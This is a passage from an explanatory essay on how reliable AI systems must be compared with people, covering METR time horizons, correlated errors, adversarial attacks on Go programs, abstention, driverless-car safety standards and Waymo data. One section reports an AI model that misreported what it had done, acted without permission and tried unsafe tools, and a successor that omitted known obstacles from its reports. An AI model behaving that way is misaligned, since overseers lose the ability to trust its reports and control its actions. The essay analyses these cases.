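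Under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would give about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. But the reported 80% horizon was only about 3 hours. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. The paper had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

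Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task continues. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that METR's curves cannot show this, because they compare different tasks. If a model fails at a steady 10% per minute on half of all tasks and a steady 1% on the other half, its overall failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After an hour the rate is close to 1%, because almost all the attempts that haven't failed yet are on the easier tasks. A developer who concluded from the curve that the model becomes less likely to fail as it works would be wrong about every task. Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate really falls within a task or only appears to because the harder tasks fail first.

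The horizons are also uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that differences between the people who timed the tasks could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed how fast horizons have grown. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for models than tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

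A model that succeeds half the time can still be very useful if its work is easy to check. Seven independent attempts at a task would include at least one success 99% of the time, and a programmer with a good automatic test could pick it out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer measurements, which include longer tasks and tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on judgment than on coding. When the task was to design new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. On work like that, seven attempts may produce nothing useful, and someone would still have to read them all.

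### One model in many places

Suppose 1,000 clinics each see a patient with the same unusual condition. If every doctor has an independent 1% chance of missing it, about 10 patients will get the wrong diagnosis. Now suppose every clinic uses a copy of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model can't recognize the condition at all. There is a 99% chance that no patient gets the wrong diagnosis and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

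The expected number of errors is 10 in both cases, so comparing averages doesn't reveal the difference. The difference matters when many errors together do more damage than the same errors spread out, for example when every bank sells the same asset on the same morning. It also matters for second opinions. Two independent doctors would both miss the condition once in 10,000 cases, but a second copy of the model repeats the first one's mistake.

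Using different models gives only limited protection, because the same attack can work against several of them. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only on KataGo, but without further training it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should not have won any games. People using the ring attack have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. They suspect self-play training instead, because without a different kind of opponent, training may never expose a program's errors.

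People's errors aren't independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks. In the photo experiments described earlier, people shared mistakes with one another, as networks did, though on the CIFAR-10 photos people's mistakes were more varied than the networks'. A fair estimate of the risk would need the error consistency of the particular doctors and models involved.

One advantage of a shared fault is that a developer who finds it can correct every copy with one update, whereas nobody can quickly retrain a million drivers. This works well if someone finds the fault early and the correction holds. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited KataGo's fault for about three years after the program's release, and later corrections have not held.

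### Letting the machine decline to answer

A machine that declines doubtful cases can leave them to a person. How often it should do so depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstention earns nothing. If the machine is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the machine should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is 99 times the good, it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

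Most well-known tests of language models effectively set λ to zero. Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four of them and found that none gives credit for abstaining. On a question with four choices, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who compete on these tests therefore have a reason to train their models to guess.

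Ravikumar also collects measurements of how well models abstain from answering. In one study across 20 question sets, models with extra reasoning training were on average 24% worse at abstaining than similar models without it, though this average covers only two pairs of models. Another group tested 36 models, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. Only 3 scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ravikumar accepts that training for honesty has narrowed the gap since then.

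Abstention also has drawbacks. In a further study that Ravikumar cites, researchers trained a model to stop calling on software tools it did not have, but this worked only when the model also became less useful in general. Abstention caused little loss in the Tower of Hanoi run. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but long answers were rare and the system could ask again.

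One reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* guessed that existing networks could read handwritten digits with only one error in a million, or even 10 million, if they declined to classify the most confusing 0.2%. Another reader doubted that this would work on harder tasks without a lot of engineering for each one. The first reader's guess would be hard to confirm because the standard test has only 10,000 digits.

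Confidence is a poor guide when somebody is attacking the system. If KataGo had been set to resign or request help whenever its estimated chance of winning fell below 90%, it would still have fallen into most of the traps, because the estimate stayed above 99% until it was too late. A system that abstains also needs a safe fallback. A program that sorts post can put a letter aside, but a self-driving car on a motorway has to keep steering. It can slow down, though, as people usually do when they see something ahead they don't understand.

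### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Random testing is a slow way to measure rare failures, so engineers concentrate their tests where they expect trouble and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If testers draw inputs with probabilities q(x) when the probabilities in real use are p(x), they can estimate the expected loss as

average of L(x) · p(x) / q(x) over the test inputs

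Suppose an automated car meets thick fog on one trip in 1,000, and crashes on one foggy trip in 1,000 and on no others. Its true crash rate is one per million trips. Testers who choose trips at random need about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. If they instead make 10,000 trips in fog, they can expect about 10 crashes, and can estimate the overall crash rate by multiplying 10/10,000 by the 1/1,000 probability of fog.

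This works only if the testers know where to look. If the car also fails when low sun shines on a wet road, and nobody thinks to test that, the estimate will be too low and the testers won't be able to tell from the results. The correction also needs an accurate figure for how often fog occurs, which may change if the company starts selling cars in another country.

Engineers can also split a disaster into stages. If a car comes too close to another on one trip in 100, fails to brake in time on one in 100 of those occasions, and then fails to swerve on one in 100 of those failures, it crashes once in a million trips. Each stage is common enough to measure in a few thousand trials, many of them in simulation. The method also takes account of slips that are later corrected, which a simple count of errors leaves out. But testers must measure the later stages under the conditions that led to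 them, because a car that swerves well on a test track may not do so on the icy road where its brakes have just failed.

Small samples can also miss the worst cases. Meyerson and colleagues estimated GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 10,000 moves before they attempted a million. If the model had usually failed on a kind of move that occurs once in 100,000, the sample would have had a 90% chance of missing it, and the full run would have included about ten such moves. They could check the completed run because every correct move in the puzzle is known, which is rarely true of paid work.

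For failures that an opponent causes, a probability may be the wrong thing to estimate, because it depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Tseng and colleagues instead measure the computing power needed to train a successful attacker, as a share of the computing power used to train the defender. Against the defender from the nine-round contest, an attacker trained with 5% as much computing power won most games when the defender searched briefly, and one trained with 26% won 42% of games when the defender searched for a long time. These figures are upper limits, because somebody may find an attack that needs less computing power, but a bank or an airport could compare them with what an attacker would be willing to spend.

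## What standard do regulators, developers and the public apply?

British law holds driverless cars to the standard of a good human driver, not an average one. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport minister to write a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles.

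A company could make every one of its driverless taxis drive well without making travel safer across the country. If the taxis drew many passengers away from trains, which are much safer than cars, more people might die.

Neither aim guarantees safety in every situation. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions. The standard is not yet in force, because both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK government promised the remaining legislation by the second half of 2027.

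### The careful driver and the average driver

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers cover 95% of miles and crash once per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers cover the other 5% and crash ten times per million. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that crashes 1.2 times per million miles would crash 17% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than careful drivers, so it would fail the British standard.

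Before the Act, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had proposed three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident
- safer overall than the average driver

Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to choose. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

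The draft principles set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the Act allows. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could already prevent injuries.

The draft also sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. Driverless cars are not in widespread use in Britain, so a developer could not collect enough crash data to show that it had met one. Officials will instead look at behaviour, including whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, adapts to the weather and acts predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping, and defines a careful driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

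Judging a car by how it drives makes it possible to test it before it has driven millions of miles. But the Department for Transport assumes that a car that drives like a careful person will crash as rarely as a careful person does. This could be wrong, because a machine may handle familiar situations well and then fail in one that no person would find difficult. The Act therefore also requires a yearly report on how the vehicles perform in use. The draft also says that the vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, so a car could not make up for hitting more cyclists by protecting its passengers better.

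### The United Nations rules

The same human standard now appears in international rules. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes the standard as requiring a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

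Manufacturers have to support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They need an audited safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. The rules do not allow a vehicle to rely on software that modifies itself while driving. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the miles a system drove before it changed are a poor guide to how it drives now.

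Adoption does not make the rules binding everywhere. Canada, for example, must first put them into its own regulations, according to Bennett Jones. The rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption according to UN News (2026), but in early 2027 according to the British consultation. The two dates may refer to different instruments.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

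Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and compares the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers across 11 crash types. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, matched to the areas, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service.

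Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries than the benchmark, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but a confidence interval does not account for mistakes in the benchmark.

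How safe a self-driving car appears can depend heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. In figures from late 2025, Waymo estimated that human drivers have 0.39 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A company that drove in Phoenix but compared itself with San Francisco's drivers would appear about 74% safer even if its cars were no safer than Phoenix's human drivers.

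Waymo's more recent figures are even better. EVwire reports that by March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver and had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, a difference of 45 crashes. These figures imply about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones, so two more crashes would lower the reduction only to about 90%. In a September update, Waymo put the reduction at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026).

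Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion human miles in the same areas and years. Companies generally have to report even minor bumps that a driver might not report to the police, so the researchers read the reports and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

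On this measure, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The next table gives the differences.

| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, all four cities | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries, all four cities | 81% lower |
| Police-reportable crashes, Phoenix | 76% lower |
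| Police-reportable crashes, Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| Police-reportable crashes, San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Police-reportable crashes, Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin sample was small. The San Francisco result may partly reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The study also counts every crash involving a Waymo car, including those someone else caused. The institute could not do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they do not have to publish how far their cars drive.

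These studies compare Waymo with actual drivers, including drunk ones, so they don't directly test the British standard. In the invented example above, careful drivers were 31% safer than average, so a car with 68% fewer crashes than average would easily meet the standard. The real gap between careful and average drivers is harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate the miles driven carefully from the rest. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted. That is closer to the British standard, but the value of the comparison depends on how accurate the model is.

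### How many miles would it take to count the deaths?

Deaths are the most important crashes and the hardest to measure, because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%. If the cars drive n miles without a death, the calculation is

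n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation uses the 3/n rule again, with a more exact death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

The required distance grows if anyone dies. The table gives the distance for fleets with a few deaths, counting each death as a separate crash.

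| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than people's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since several people may die in one crash. That changes the answer only to 291 million miles. Proving a modest improvement would require far more driving. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the RAND Corporation, where Kalra and Paddock worked, estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so 5 billion miles would take it about 24 years at that pace.

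But testing can show sooner that a very safe car is safer than human drivers. A car with a tenth of human drivers' death rate has a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for a car with the same death rate as human drivers.

Waymo's peer-reviewed study covers 56.7 million miles, far too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, with a 54% chance of none. Even 220 million miles without a death would fall short of the 275 million needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the national rate. The national rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities.

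Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before a company starts selling autonomous cars. A mailing-list message called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds that their calculation assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to the confidence they already have.

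Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than human drivers, and think there is a 10% chance that it is half as safe. After 50 million miles without a death, they should be about 96% sure that it is ten times safer. This is a sensible way to reason, but much of the argument then depends on the original 90%, which the company may have a strong incentive to overstate.

### One reader, two readers or the patient

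In medicine, the human baseline can be stricter than one person's performance. Two radiologists normally read each set of X-ray images in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether AI could take over part of this work. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to the usual two readers or to screening in which software first rated the risk in each examination. Most of the examinations rated by the software then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two. These radiologists could also see what the software had marked as suspicious.

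The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with two readers. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% with two readers, without noticeably more false alarms, and it reduced the number of readings by 44%.

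The standard was therefore the performance of two human readers, measured by a patient outcome. This is a better measure than the software's agreement with a radiologist, because a radiologist can be wrong. It does not show that fewer women die, which would take many more years to establish. The trial compared two ways of organizing people and software and did not test the software alone, so a hospital could not use the result to justify dismissing all its radiologists.

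### OpenAI compares a model with its predecessor

Developers of language models often compare a new model with an older one instead of with people. For example, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's resistance to attempts to get around its restrictions by comparing it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, such a comparison contributed to a decision not to release a model.

OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story on CNA. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes by failing to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

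The AI model that OpenAI decided not to release was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* between a model that is lazy and stops at every obstacle and one that works around every obstacle and may do things nobody authorized. An average over all tasks could have hidden the extra deception, because the gains in finishing work might have outweighed it.

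Testers could have set a human baseline by giving office workers the same tasks and counting how often they misreported their work or exceeded their instructions. But matching that baseline would have been a weak defence of the model, because employers can discipline dishonest workers and because a company can copy a dishonest model into thousands of offices.

If each model is compared with the last one, a company can meet the standard without ever having a safe model. It also doesn't have to improve on every test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out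 known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Psychologists have found that people often forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments in which participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. The participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

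Later experiments make this look less like a general dislike of machines. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. These findings matter for driverless cars because passengers have to give up their own judgement and can't adjust the steering.

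Surveys suggest that many people want driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed about 500 people in China in 2019 on the levels of risk they would accept. They concluded that, to be accepted, self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes would just meet this standard if deaths fell equally, but its 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes would not.

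Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan offered an explanation in 2021 for why people want driverless cars to be safer than the average driver, based on three studies with 4,566 participants. Besides distrusting algorithms, people tend to think they drive better than average. Most people who believe they are safer than 80% of drivers are wrong, but they will see a driverless car that is only as safe as the average driver as less safe than driving themselves.

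British evidence suggests a less demanding standard. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places and found moderate support for the "careful and competent" standard. Support grew when participants understood that this standard was higher than the average driver's level. Participants described good driving in terms of what a driver does rather than crash statistics, and some suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

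A survey by DG Cities, also described in the consultation, found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, although a standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support. When the survey tested ways of presenting self-driving cars, describing their safety features worked better than pointing out how often human drivers make mistakes. The human-error reply therefore seems to be a poor way to win people over, whether or not it is a sound argument.

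People may act differently from how they answer surveys. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Those passengers evidently found the cars safe enough, or at least convenient enough, to ride in, but the cyclists and pedestrians who share the road with the cars did not make that choice.

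### Is a stricter bar worth the wait?

One reasonable argument for holding machines to a higher standard than people is that their users have less control over the risk. A driver chooses which risks to take, while a passenger in a driverless taxi can do little about the car's decisions. This supports a higher standard for risks imposed on people, but a passenger in an ordinary taxi has hardly more control, and nobody requires taxi drivers to be five times as safe as other drivers.

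Accountability is a separate concern. A court can punish a reckless driver, but when a driverless car crashes, it may be unclear whether the owner, the manufacturer or a software supplier should be held responsible. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, asks regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear. Meeting that request depends more on good liability rules than on a lower crash rate, because people injured by even a very safe car still need someone to compensate them.

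Scale is a stronger reason to hold machines to a stricter standard, because a fault in one program can affect a whole fleet at once. But a standard based on the average crash rate protects poorly against such faults. A regulator worried about them would do better to demand close monitoring and the power to stop the fleet.

Human drivers continue to cause harm during any wait for safer driverless cars. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared possible release dates. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

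Whether to release driverless cars that are only somewhat safer than people depends on how long doing so would delay better ones. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. On a rough estimate, if driverless cars took over a tenth of all driving and were 20% safer than people, they would save about 780 lives a year, or 3,900 over five years. If engineers could make the cars 80% safer than people after those five years, the improved cars would save about 3,100 lives a year. Releasing the earlier cars is then clearly right, provided that the better ones still arrive on time. But if crashes by the earlier cars caused a public backlash that delayed the better ones by more than 15 months, the early release would lead to more deaths than it prevented.
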